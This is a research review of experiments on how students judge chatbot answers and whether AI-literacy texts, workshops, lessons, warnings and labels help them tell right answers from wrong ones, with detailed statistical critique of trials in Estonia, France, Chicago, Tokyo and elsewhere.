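People do not start out averse to algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgment, although they cite earlier studies in which people relied more on friends for recommendations of books, films and jokes. Dietvorst and colleagues likewise expect people to be more willing to use algorithms when people do not see the algorithms' errors, or when the predictions are almost perfect. Both conditions are often met when students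 use chatbots for school subjects.

The findings on aversion and over-reliance are therefore compatible. People tend to rely on a system while its errors are rare or hidden, and to rely on it less when feedback makes the errors obvious. How much less probably depends on what else they have to go on. Participants in the forecasting studies could use their own forecasts instead, and the model gave them only a number, without reasons. In experiment 1 by Jones and colleagues, participants were unsure of the answer and the assistant gave arguments for its own. Many followed it even after four known errors.

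A student stuck on a new topic is closer to the second situation. If her teacher finds a mistake in the chatbot's answer, she may go back to it the same evening because she has no answer of her own. If she stops using it, she loses the 95% of its answers that were right. She would gain more by noticing what kind of question it got wrong, but participants in these experiments had little chance to learn that because the researchers chose when the assistant would be wrong without regard to the question's subject.

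## Trials of short explanatory texts

A teacher can tell a student in a few minutes how often a chatbot is wrong and on which kinds of question, which the student may need years of marked homework to find out alone. The easiest way to do this is with a page or two of text. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tried this with Estonian pupils in their final year of school. Pupils who read the text were more cautious, but there is no sign that they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

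Earlier research had given some reason for optimism. Puppart and Aru cite a study in which clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely than those who were extremely familiar with it to choose the treatment an AI recommended. But people who know a lot about AI probably differ from others in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show what a few minutes of reading would do.

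### Eight puzzles with ChatGPT's answers

Puppart and Aru invited 72 schools, and ten took part. In October 2024, 42 pupils completed an online questionnaire, and the analysis covers 36 of them, aged 18 or 19. Puppart and Aru randomly assigned each pupil to read either the full text or only its opening. The nineteen who read the full text took 4.3 minutes on average, and the seventeen who read only the opening took 0.9 minutes.

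The text opened with a description of ChatGPT and its strengths, such as its constant availability. The rest covered how ChatGPT works, how to write a good prompt and what can go wrong. Pupils read that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, that it may fail even simple problems in mathematics and logic, and that it sometimes invents facts and references. Screenshots showed real mistakes, including one in which ChatGPT named the statesman Jaan Tõnisson as Estonia's first Olympic silver medallist instead of Martin Klein, who won the medal in 1912. Pupils also read that ChatGPT sounds confident when it is wrong and that its errors can seem unpredictable. The text ended by advising them to ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning, and check facts in other sources.

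Both groups then worked on eight puzzles from the Kangaroo mathematics competition, written for pupils in grades 7 and 8. Each puzzle appeared above a screenshot of a real answer from GPT-4o, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Pupils decided whether to use the answer and, if not, picked one of four other options.

In one of the puzzles, Tiit thinks his clock is 5 minutes fast, but it is really 10 minutes slow. Leo thinks his clock is 10 minutes slow, but it is really 5 minutes fast. When Tiit thinks it is 12:00, what time does Leo think it is? Tiit's clock must show 12:05, because he subtracts 5 minutes, so the true time is 12:15. Leo's clock then shows 12:20, and he adds 10 minutes to get 12:30. GPT-4o went wrong in its first step by putting Tiit's clock at 11:55, as if he thought it was slow.

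Half of the 36 pupils accepted GPT-4o's answer to this puzzle. Of the 18 who rejected it, only one then chose 12:30. Across all four puzzles with wrong answers, pupils rejected GPT-4o's answer 69 times and then chose the right option in 22 of those cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In *Gümnaasiumiõpilaste liigne tuginemine ChatGPT valedele soovitustele*, an Estonian thesis on the same data, Puppart (2025) argues that final-year pupils could spot these errors without being able to solve the puzzles. Some may have done so, but others probably rejected the answer on a vague suspicion, which would lead them to reject right answers too.

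### More caution without better judgment

Puppart and Aru report the percentages of wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected. The other figures in this table follow from those percentages but are not in their paper.

| | Full text (19 pupils) | Opening only (17 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 37 of 76 (48.7%) | 38 of 68 (55.9%) |
| Right answers rejected | 28 of 76 (36.8%) | 13 of 68 (19.1%) |
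| Discrimination (d′) | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | −0.15 | −0.51 |
| Sound decisions | 57.2% | 62.5% |

Pupils who read the full text accepted 56% of all the answers, compared with 68% in the other group. They rejected significantly more right answers (p = .025), but the difference in wrong answers accepted was not significant. Their d′ was about half that of the other group. If every decision is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in d′ runs from about −1.0 to +0.25. The result therefore does not show that the text made pupils worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a small improvement remains possible.

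At face value, the text stopped pupils from accepting about 7 in every 100 wrong answers and led them to reject about 18 more in every 100 right ones. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the text is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does at least two and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the chatbot were wrong only 5% of the time and pupils behaved the same way, accepting a wrong answer would have to do almost 50 times as much harm, and the share of sound decisions would fall from 79% to 63%. However, pupils might be less suspicious of a chatbot that made fewer mistakes.

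### What a trial with 36 pupils can rule out

The paper's title is more definite than its evidence justifies. For over-reliance, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. A fall of 27 points would mean the text had halved the number of wrong answers pupils accepted. Puppart and Aru conclude that the true effect is probably not large, but their data cannot rule out a large one. They would have needed about 250 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference.

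The reported p-value for over-reliance, .236, matches a one-sided test for a decrease, which fits the prediction in Puppart's thesis that over-reliance would fall. A two-sided test, like the one used for under-reliance, would give about .47. Neither value is close to significance, so the conclusion is the same with either test.

The rise in under-reliance is also less certain than its p-value suggests. Puppart and Aru excluded five pupils for reading the full text in less than 30 seconds, which removed hasty readers from that group but not from the control group. Hasty readers may also accept answers hastily. If so, the control group would have accepted more right and wrong answers even if the text had no effect. If the five excluded pupils had accepted every right answer, under-reliance in the full-text group would have been 29%, and the difference between the groups would not have been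 significant.

Two puzzles account for 31 of the 41 cases of under-reliance, in which pupils rejected a right answer. One asked how many ways there are to choose two non-consecutive training days a week. The answer is 14, but a pupil who forgets that Monday follows Sunday will get 15. She then has a reason unrelated to her opinion of chatbots to reject GPT-4o's correct answer.

Some pupils may also have rejected answers they believed. The on-screen question was whether they used ChatGPT's recommendation, which measures reliance rather than trust. A pupil who thought an answer was probably right but wanted to solve the puzzle herself would have chosen "no". The full text ended with a reminder that ChatGPT does not replace thinking, which may have made more pupils want to solve the puzzles themselves.

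### Why the text may have failed

One of Puppart and Aru's two explanations for the lack of a clear effect on over-reliance is that pupils did not learn enough. Those given the full text felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations (2.95 against 2.77 on a four-point scale). They may already have known that ChatGPT makes mistakes. This would explain why they accepted almost as many wrong answers as the control group. It would not explain why they rejected more right ones, unless the text reminded them to consider that danger.

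The other explanation is that knowing about AI does not change how people think when they use it. Pupils in both groups took about 1.6 minutes to decide on each answer, so the text does not seem to have made them more deliberate. Pupils who spent longer on the wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41). Puppart and Aru link this to the idea that over-reliance comes from fast thinking. But pupils who spent longer on the right answers rejected more of them (0.35). Slower pupils may have been more cautious, though Puppart suggests instead that the puzzles with right answers were easy, so able pupils recognised those answers quickly.

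A simpler possibility is that the text made pupils distrust ChatGPT in general. Puppart and Aru doubt this because general distrust should also have reduced over-reliance. In the thesis, however, Puppart suggests that pupils may have adopted a rule such as "if you don't know, don't trust", and sees its influence in both kinds of decision. The thesis is more convincing, because over-reliance was 7 points lower with the full text. If the text had raised pupils' thresholds for trusting an answer by the observed amount and left their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones (d′) unchanged, over-reliance would have been about 42% and under-reliance about 30%. The actual figures were 49% and 37%, and chance could explain the difference.

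Pupils also had few opportunities to use what they had read, because they saw screenshots and could not ask ChatGPT the question again or request a clearer explanation. The trial therefore tested the text's warnings much more than its tips, and it provides little evidence about whether pupils would write better prompts or check more facts afterwards.

The warning about mathematics and logic was accurate for GPT-4o, but it applied equally to all eight puzzles. It gave pupils who took it seriously a reason to doubt every answer, but no way to tell which four were wrong.

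### Two earlier texts that reduced over-reliance

Puppart and Aru contrast their result with two earlier experiments. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel had university students read a five-minute text about AI. Over-reliance and under-reliance both fell, so d′ rose.

The other text, which Chiang and Yin (2021) used in *You'd Better Stop!*, was narrower. They told participants that an AI system performs worse on cases unlike those it was trained on. Participants who read this relied significantly less on the system's wrong advice.

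Differences between the systems may explain part of the contrast. The earlier experiments used simulated AI systems that participants had not used before, whereas the Estonian pupils judged answers from ChatGPT. Puppart argues that users form a general impression of a system's competence because judging every answer separately takes too much effort. A short text may have more influence on people who are still forming that impression than on people who have used a chatbot for a year or two.

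The content of the text may also matter. Chiang and Yin told people when the system was likely to fail. Anyone who can recognise an unusual case can then be wary of the system's advice on it and still accept the rest. A learner who knows only that errors are unpredictable has no basis for doubting some answers more than others.

The results on over-reliance may also be compatible, since the Estonian trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The results on under-reliance are harder to reconcile, because under-reliance fell in Morrill and Noetel's experiment and rose in the Estonian trial. Puppart and Aru give no sample sizes or effect sizes for the two earlier experiments, so readers cannot tell from their comparison which of these differences mattered.

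More recent work has not produced a close replication with students. In a New Zealand dissertation, *Investigating Perceived Reliability of ChatGPT Outputs through Design Change & Educational Interventions*, Ruffell (2025) tested whether a seminar and tutorial on the unreliability of generative AI would lower students' opinion of ChatGPT's output. Most of the differences were not significant. The teaching was also meant to lower students' trust rather than improve their judgment.

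Short videos can change how people think about language models. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, by Fan and others (2025), describes an experiment in which 470 participants watched a video presenting the models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models have capacities such as intentions and memory. A follow-up with 604 people confirmed this, but the effects on reliance were less straightforward. Correcting students' ideas about how chatbots work may therefore do little to help them decide which answers to accept.

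### General and specific warnings

A general warning that chatbots make mistakes lowers students' trust in every answer by about the same amount, so it should raise c without changing d′. A specific warning about where mistakes are common or how to recognise them can raise d′ if students see both answers it applies to and answers it doesn't.

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested a general warning with 61 university students in a laboratory and 70 adults online. Participants either sorted abstract figures according to rules they did not know or judged whether pictures were real or fake. They did this once alone and once with advice, supposedly from an AI, that became much less accurate partway through. Some participants were told to remain sceptical and check each piece of advice, and the others received neutral instructions. The three best performers in the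 laboratory each received a €40 bonus, so participants there had some reason to take care.

Peters and Scharlau measured how much the AI's advice changed participants' d′, a measure of how well they sorted the pictures. Across the four experiments, the sceptical instructions did not help and may have done slight harm. *Interacting with fallible AI* reports a benefit only for the students who sorted abstract figures in the laboratory. After the period of bad advice, participants in both conditions reported more trust in the AI and less distrust, the opposite of what Peters and Scharlau had expected. Telling people to check evidently does little good when they have no good way to do so. However, the AI's advice was only a label with no explanation, so the results may not apply fully to chatbots.

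Results for fake images are more encouraging. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), brief tips about particular visual flaws helped people recognise AI-generated images without making them more suspicious of real ones. The researchers attribute this to choosing flaws that are strong evidence of a fake and showing the tips only once. In an earlier study that repeated its tips, participants began to call more images synthetic overall.

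Anyone can see an extra finger in a picture, but noticing the mistake about Tiit's clock requires working through the step. For most schoolwork, a short text can more realistically teach students which kinds of question to check the answers to than how to spot mistakes at a glance.

Adults can respond selectively to advice about which kinds of question to ask a chatbot. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to a short animation, a set of images or a control condition, and analysed results from 592 of them. Both interventions made people less willing to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions, but not lower-risk ones. This is a sensible response to the stakes, but it does not show that participants could predict where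 ChatGPT is inaccurate. The trial also measured intentions rather than behaviour.

A warning can change behaviour in one situation without lowering trust in general. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 participants, in which short warnings cut a chatbot's effect on people's political attitudes and beliefs by 48%. Participants' overall trust in generative AI fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance. The results don't show that people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones, because they may have resisted both.

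A specific text could advise students to accept most answers about school science but look up every reference. The Estonian trial used only mathematical and logical puzzles, so it could not have detected a benefit from such advice.

Specific warnings also go out of date. In 2024, it was reasonable to tell pupils that ChatGPT might fail a simple logic puzzle, but current models would very probably solve all four puzzles that GPT-4o got wrong. Pupils who read the same text today would learn to distrust the chatbot on questions it now nearly always gets right.

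## Trials of lessons with practice

A lesson can let pupils question a chatbot, judge the reply and ask again, which the Estonian text only described. After one such lesson in France, pupils asked more follow-up questions when the first reply was likely to be inadequate. After another in Chicago, high school students largely stopped accepting unchecked answers about current events, but several still submitted sources that did not exist. Neither study gave students a controlled mixture of true and false answers to judge, so it is hard to tell whether they judged answers better or just became more cautious.

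### A two-hour workshop in France

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Olivier Clerc and colleagues at the French research institute Inria compared 76 pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. The pupils were about 13 to 15 years old and went to the same middle school.

The workshop alternated short talks with guided practice and discussion. Pupils learned how language models generate text and why they hallucinate, show bias or agree too readily. They also learned to include context in their questions, ask for step-by-step explanations, follow up on particular points, and check whether an answer was plausible and consistent.

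Two days later, both groups spent up to 90 minutes on six science problems like those in the study by Abdelghani and colleagues. Three suggested prompts contained the details the chatbot needed, and three were deliberately vague. Pupils could instead write their own prompts, and they could ask follow-up questions before writing a final answer. Most pupils used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old. A larger model, GPT-4o, marked the final answers after the researchers had compared its marks with human marks on a sample.

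| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Follow-up question after accepting a vague prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| d′ for telling good prompts from vague ones | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The clearest difference was in follow-up questions (p < .001). The two groups followed up about equally often after good prompts, so trained pupils were not simply asking more questions in every case. Trained pupils who followed up after a vague prompt scored about 5 points out of 20 higher on their final answers than those who did not, while untrained pupils showed no such gain. The workshop may have taught pupils what to ask, but abler pupils may also have followed up more often, and the estimate is very imprecise.

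The difference in final scores is less certain. Clerc and colleagues report a p-value of .040 from a test that compares ranks. The averages differ by 1.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 2.4, which includes zero.

### Class timetables and missing pupils

Class timetables determined who attended the workshop, which makes this a quasi-experiment. The groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, but nobody measured how good they were at science.

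The rank test also treats pupils as independent, although pupils in the same class tend to resemble one another. If each class had 20 pupils and a tenth of the variation in scores lay between classes, the margin of error would be about 1.7 times as wide, and chance could easily explain the difference in final scores. The difference in follow-up questions is large enough that chance would be less likely to explain it.

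Another 27 pupils, roughly a quarter of those who attended the workshop, missed the test. If they were weaker or less motivated than their classmates, their absence raised the workshop group's average. The difference in scores would disappear only if they had averaged about 7.2, some four points below the workshop pupils who took the test.

The control group may have lost similar pupils without a record, because control pupils had only one session and anyone who missed it was probably never counted. If so, the absences would have distorted the comparison less than one would expect from the figure of 27. Clerc and colleagues also excluded 19 pupils who did not finish all six problems.

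### Judging prompts and judging answers

The d′ in the French trial measures how well pupils told good prompts from vague ones, so a pupil could recognise every vague prompt and still believe a false answer to a good prompt.

Even for prompts, the evidence of better discrimination is weak. The difference of 0.25 in d′ was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.59. A trial would need around 430 pupils to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and more to account for pupils in the same class being similar.

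Clerc and colleagues found no difference in how readily the two groups accepted prompts after separating out skill. They measured this readiness with β rather than c. The two are related by β = e^(d′ × c), where d′ measures skill. When d′ is small, β stays close to 1 whether or not pupils are cautious.

The workshop may have made pupils more cautious about prompts, more skilled at judging them, or both. Calculated from the published averages, c is about −0.57 for untrained pupils and −0.30 for trained ones, which is a shift towards caution, but β is 0.85 for both groups. On the same figures, trained pupils accepted about 5 percentage points fewer good prompts and 15 points fewer vague ones. These values are rough because they combine averages of individual pupils' d′ with acceptance rates for whole groups.

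Extra caution seems to have done little harm to the trained pupils' scores. Untrained pupils scored 4.3 points lower on problems where they rejected a good prompt than on those where they accepted one, while trained pupils scored 1.6 points higher. Pupils chose which prompts to reject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rejecting them, but rejecting a suggestion plausibly does less harm to someone who can write a good replacement.

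Pupils' ratings of the chatbot's replies bear more directly on trust. Both groups rated replies to good prompts higher than replies to vague ones, and the difference was larger among trained pupils (p = .012). One version of the paper describes this as more accurate judgment of answers, and another only as greater sensitivity to the type of prompt. The second description is safer, because a reply to a vague prompt can be incomplete without being false.

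Pupils' reported trust in AI did not change significantly after the workshop, and neither did their scores on the questionnaire's other five scales, once the results were corrected for multiple comparisons. A lesson can apparently change what pupils do with a chatbot's reply without making them more suspicious of chatbots in general.

### A lesson on hallucinations in Chicago

In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Grace Li and Jonathan Liu of the University of Chicago, with colleagues, studied students' habits before and after a 2.5-hour lesson on hallucinations. The lesson was part of a three-week summer course for high school students in June 2025, and 19 of the 30 students agreed to take part in the study. Most were about to enter their last two years of school, and 16 had taken a computing course. The study had no control group.

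The lesson covered the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has no training data, and students tried to find the cutoffs of several models. They learned why a model can produce a convincing reference to an article that does not exist, and did an exercise on sycophancy. The teachers explained that web search makes chatbots more reliable but does not eliminate errors, and recommended checking answers against other sources.

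Before and after the lesson, students answered questions about current events and found ten sources for one side of a debate. They worked on a page with a chatbot that used GPT-4o by default and could not search the web, but they could also use Google or other tools. The page recorded what they typed and pasted and when they left it. The researchers used students' written reflections to work out what they did after leaving the page.

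One of the first questions was which team the basketball player Luka Dončić played for. He had moved from Dallas to Los Angeles in February 2025, but the chatbot sometimes answered Dallas because the move came after its knowledge cutoff. When students asked the chatbot these questions first and it gave an answer, it was wrong 71% of the time.

Nine students accepted an unchecked answer before the lesson, and one did so afterwards, though another passage in the paper gives the first figure as eight. The second exercise had two questions rather than four, which may explain part of the drop but probably not all of it. A student who accepted one in four answers without checking would have a 56% chance of accepting no unchecked answers in a two-question exercise, even if their habits hadn't changed.

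The number of students who submitted at least one non-existent source fell only from seven to four. Four students stopped submitting such sources and one started, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The measure may also miss some progress, because a student who went from six such sources to one would show no improvement.

By the end of the lesson, 16 of the 19 students could describe the knowledge cutoff, up from one at the start of the course, and 18 could describe how a model makes up plausible text such as references, up from three. Earlier parts of the course, which had covered how models are trained, may have contributed to these gains. Several students still submitted invented references, and lack of knowledge about them cannot explain why.

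### Why students checked facts more than sources

To check a fact about a concert, a student could paste the question into Google as easily as into the chatbot and get an answer from a better source in the same time. Finding ten articles without a chatbot, however, requires choosing search terms and reading through the results. In the first round, students had ten minutes for the whole task, or about a minute per source.

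Several students said they used a chatbot to find sources because it was quicker. One kept the links that worked and asked for replacements for the rest until there were ten. Another switched from searching the web to asking a chatbot for sources, then pasted each title into Google to make sure it existed. This was a sensible way to use an unreliable tool, because checking that an article exists is much easier than finding one. Other students skipped the check, as did many of the chemistry students in Michigan whose assignment required it.

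Feedback also differed between the two tasks. The class reviewed the answers to the first set of current events questions, so students who had relied on the chatbot saw their mistakes at once. Four said this was why they switched to a search engine. One wrote, "Last time, LLM lied to me." In the other task, nobody told the students which of their sources did not exist.

The study cannot separate these explanations, because the task that was easier to check was also the one with feedback. It also cannot show how much the lesson itself contributed, because students who did the first exercise and saw the right answers without a lesson might have improved almost as much. Jones and colleagues found a similar effect of feedback in experiments with adults and undergraduates.

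An exercise like this may also teach students to expect more errors than they will usually meet. With a chatbot that was wrong 71% of the time, almost anyone who checked would find a mistake quickly. (Students also checked more often when the chatbot's reply expressed doubt.)

It is unclear whether the students became more selective or only more suspicious of the chatbot. Switching to a search engine for news is well calibrated, because a model without web access has no information about events after its training cutoff. One student chose between models according to their cutoff dates, which suggests some selectivity. The first exercise included one question the chatbot could answer from its training data, about the 2018 Oscars. The second had no such question, so students who had learned to distrust the chatbot on every subject would have done as well on it as selective students.

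### A module on writing prompts

*Learning to Use AI for Learning* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes an online module that teaches secondary school students to use chatbots responsibly. The first of two studies collected data from 111 students in six classrooms in East Asia in June 2024. The paper appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, an AI research conference, in March 2026.

Students wrote prompts for three situations: exploring a biology topic, preparing for a geography quiz, and getting help with mathematics homework. They saw a chatbot's reply to each prompt, and GPT-4o then graded the prompt. A good prompt had to be relevant, clear and concise, and give some background. In the homework situation, it also had to ask for help without asking for the answer.

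The share of students who included background rose from 4% on the first prompt to 11% on the third. Students' performance on the other criteria common to all three prompts did not change significantly. On a six-question multiple-choice test about using AI, students averaged 4.4 both before and after the module. Their confidence that they knew how to use AI to help them learn rose by 10.4%.

Xiao and colleagues did not measure students' trust in the chatbot's answers or their ability to find errors in them. They also had no comparison group, so part of the change in confidence may have come from doing the same activity three times. A second study tried out new test questions. In one of them, students saw a prompt and the chatbot's response, and had to judge whether the prompt would produce good study material, not whether the response was true.

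The verdicts of the grader, GPT-4o, on the prompts matched those of human graders about 92% of the time. In one case, it judged a prompt about the water cycle that ended by asking for an answer in Sanskrit to be irrelevant to the topic. Teachers had told students that the grader could make mistakes, but the researchers did not examine whether students disagreed with its wrong verdicts more often than with its right ones. That comparison would have shown whether students noticed errors in feedback on their own work.

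Students who write clearer prompts may get better answers, as the French pupils did in the earlier study by Abdelghani and colleagues. This can reduce over-reliance because students see fewer bad answers, but it doesn't make them any better prepared for the errors that remain.

### Exercises with planted errors

Some lessons ensure that students encounter mistakes. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students built and tested their own chatbots. A second model graded each student's instructions to the chatbot for clarity, coherence and how specific their constraints were. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be fluent but wrong. Students did not know about this and could not turn it off. The errors stopped once their instructions no longer received a low grade.

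This design gives students practice with plausible errors in a setting where the teacher knows the truth. But it also ties errors to poor instructions, so a student might conclude that a chatbot with good instructions can be trusted, even though real models also make mistakes when answering clear questions. Planting a few errors at random, regardless of how good the instructions are, would avoid giving that impression.

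Exercises in which every solution is flawed, like the one in the study by Borse and colleagues, may teach students to find fault with correct work too. A teacher could check for this by mixing in correct solutions.

*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Senhao Xiong, 2026) describes a larger trial that included both kinds of advice. The participants were 480 second-year students in 24 classes at three vocational colleges in Chongqing, China. Xiong randomly assigned whole classes to one of four conditions: AI with a structured decision-making method, AI alone, the method alone, or neither. Students worked on career decisions in four weekly 45-minute sessions.

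The method, called TRACE, has five steps. Students define the decision, review the evidence and its uncertainty, compare alternatives, clarify what matters to them, and then act and revise their choice if necessary. The prompts for these steps became shorter each week so that students would have to remember the method themselves.

Students who had trained with AI later judged ten pieces of advice without the TRACE prompts. Some of the advice was correct, and the rest contained a factual error, ignored a constraint, conflicted with the person's values or was based on too little information. A student's response counted as appropriate only if the action, the final judgment and the explanation all suited the case. A student who rejected everything would therefore fail on the correct advice, and vague suspicion of the rest would not be enough.

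Xiong registered the trial in August 2026, after it had ended, and the public entry gives no results. More students dropped out of the group that had AI alone, where results from the main assessment of their judgments were missing for 17 of 120 students, compared with 6 of the 120 who had AI and TRACE. The results will be most informative if reported separately for correct and flawed advice.

Evidence from ordinary courses is weaker. *Demystify, Use, Reflect* (2025) reports surveys of 244 undergraduates before and after a spring 2025 computing course. The course taught how language models work and gave students practice in using them. Afterwards, more students said they checked facts and compared sources, and fewer said they had a model solve whole problems. These self-reports probably overstate how much students check.

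### Estonia's national programme

Schools are introducing AI lessons faster than researchers can test them. Fortune reported in August 2026 that middle and high school students in Charleston, in the United States, would have online and classroom lessons on how AI tools work. Estonia has gone further with AI Leap, a national programme that began in 2025. According to Apolitical, a platform for public servants, it consists of a learning app for students, training for teachers and a study of whether these work. Eurydice, the European network on education systems, reported in November 2026 that the programme had expanded into vocational education.

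The published material about AI Leap covers its risks and reception but does not test whether pupils get better at judging chatbot answers. *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, reports that an independent analysis from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics covers 12 risks, from the reliability of assessment to data protection. AI Leap stresses that the scenarios in the analysis are not predictions.

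Another article in the newspaper, *Tehisaru* (2026), describes interviews with 22 students and 11 teachers at five upper secondary schools between February and April 2026. The interviewer asked about trust in AI, among other things, and was most surprised by how much the schools differed. At some, people did not know how to create an account or change a password. A national average could therefore hide a large effect in schools that use the programme well by combining their results with those from schools that hardly use it.

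Researchers also cannot easily find pupils who have never used a chatbot. Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, said on a podcast from Estonia's e-Governance Academy that around 90% of the country's high school students were already using language models in 2024. Researchers could still randomly assign schools to start a particular lesson at different times and compare them. Until the later schools started, their pupils would have ordinary experience with chatbots but not the lesson.

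### New tasks and lasting habits

The studies differ in whether they could detect better judgment, and in how soon after the instruction they tested it.

| Instruction | What the researchers could compare | Final test or survey |
|---|---|---|
| French workshop | Use of good and vague prompts, and ratings of the replies | New science problems, two days later |
| Chicago lesson | Checking of answers and sources, mostly where errors were likely | New questions of the same two kinds, directly after the lesson |
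| Prompt-writing module | Quality of prompts, test scores and confidence | The same multiple-choice questions, directly after practice |
| TRACE course in Chongqing | Responses to correct and flawed advice | New career decisions, less than six weeks after the last session |
| American computing course | Students' descriptions of how they used AI | A survey after the course |

The French trial is the best evidence that pupils can apply what they learned to new problems. The workshop taught general ways of questioning a chatbot, and pupils used some of them two days later in science. But both sessions took place at school, and the connection between them was obvious. Pupils also rarely receive a suggested prompt at home, so their habit of asking follow-up questions is more likely to help them there than their choice of prompts.

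The Chicago results show that students can learn to check one kind of chatbot answer without checking another. Three of the four students who submitted non-existent sources after the lesson had checked their answers about current events in the same session. Before the lesson, four of the 19 students had taken precautions in both tasks, compared with about six expected if the two habits were unrelated. With so few students the difference means little, but there is no sign that some students were careful in general and others careless. Teachers who want students to check references will probably have to practise that with them, because practice with news questions may not carry over.

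No published result shows whether such habits last even a month. The Estonian text trial also tested pupils immediately after they read. The habit of checking may fade because checks in school subjects rarely find an error. The habit of asking follow-up questions may last longer, since a clearer explanation is useful even when the first answer was correct.

The Chicago lesson's warning about recent events is already outdated, because a chatbot that searches the web could answer most of the questions in the exercise. The advice to look up references is less outdated.

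Researchers can follow people for longer by keeping records of their conversations. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 87 university and college educators who took an online course on AI and built chatbots for their own work. The researchers collected more than 17,000 messages over a year and a half from the educators, their peers and the people who later used the chatbots. Similar records from a school could show whether pupils still ask follow-up questions months after a workshop.

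## Experiments with warnings, expressed uncertainty and shorter answers

Developers can also change how a chatbot answers, which affects every student who uses it, including those who never have a lesson on AI. Researchers have tried adding warnings, making the chatbot express doubt, shortening its replies and showing search results beside them. In experiments with adults, some of these changes helped people tell true answers from false ones, most clearly the search results. Trials with pupils and other learners also found changes in behaviour. They provide less evidence about whether learners got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, mostly because the chatbot's answers contained no errors or the trials reported only how learners responded to wrong answers.

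### A warning about a tutor that made no mistakes

In autumn 2025, Nagashima and colleagues tested a warning on seventh-graders, aged 12 and 13, at a secondary school in Tokyo. The 252 pupils in the analysis practised systems of linear equations with a computer tutor during two lessons. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave them hints and feedback.

A pop-up message appeared three times, whenever the tutor, Maddox, introduced a new method. Some pupils saw a warning that Maddox "can make mistakes" and advice to think critically about its guidance. The others saw only an instruction to read its messages carefully. Maddox made no mistakes and worked the same way for both groups. The researchers had written its hints and feedback in advance, without a language model.

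| | Warned | Not warned | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint requests per step | 1.09 | 0.75 | .02 |
| Error rate per step | 0.49 | 0.46 | .61 |
| Time per step | 1.60 | 1.36 | .39 |

Warned pupils asked for about a third of a standard deviation more hints. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.6 extra hints per step, partly because only twelve pupils in each class got the warning. A simple correction for testing three outcomes raises the p-value to about .06. If the effect is real, it could come from the mention of mistakes or from the advice to think critically, since the other message contained neither.

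Asking for more hints does not necessarily show better judgment, because the hints came from Maddox. A pupil who doubts a hint and asks for another is consulting the same source again, like a student who repeats a question to a chatbot. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warning may instead have made pupils more aware of their own uncertainty, so that they wanted more support. They also mention help abuse, in which pupils click through hints to get to the answer without thinking. If that happened, the warned pupils were relying on the tutor more than the others were.

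The trial could not have shown pupils getting better at telling right hints from wrong ones, because they never saw a wrong one. If the warning lowered their trust in Maddox, it made that trust less well calibrated. The researchers had also planned to compare test scores before and after the lessons, but many pupils missed the second test because classes were cancelled.

### Labels on AI-generated posts

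Labels that identify content as AI-generated are a milder kind of warning. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested these labels in June 2025 with 60 students aged 15 to 18 at a high school in a county town in Henan, China. Each student saw six replies from social media bots and six news posts illustrated with AI-generated images. The researchers randomly assigned students to see no labels, simple labels or detailed labels. On the bots' replies, the simple label read "AI social bots", and the detailed label added a text box explaining that a large language model produced the replies.

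Simple labels raised students' trust in the bots but lowered their trust in the news posts and their willingness to share them. Detailed labels slightly lowered trust in the bots and greatly reduced sharing of the news. Light internet users benefited most from simple labels, while heavy users gained more from detailed ones. These comparisons between types of user are very uncertain because the study had 60 students split into three groups.

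Half of the news stories were true and half were false, but all the images were AI-generated. In the labelled groups, the labels therefore appeared on true and false stories alike and could not help students tell which to believe, so the general fall in trust in the news looks like caution rather than a better ability to spot false stories. The students were also looking at social media posts, which they may treat differently from a chatbot's answers to their own questions.

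### Warnings beside true and false answers

*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots to search for information, found that participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. A warning that only lowered trust would therefore prevent some mistakes and cause others.

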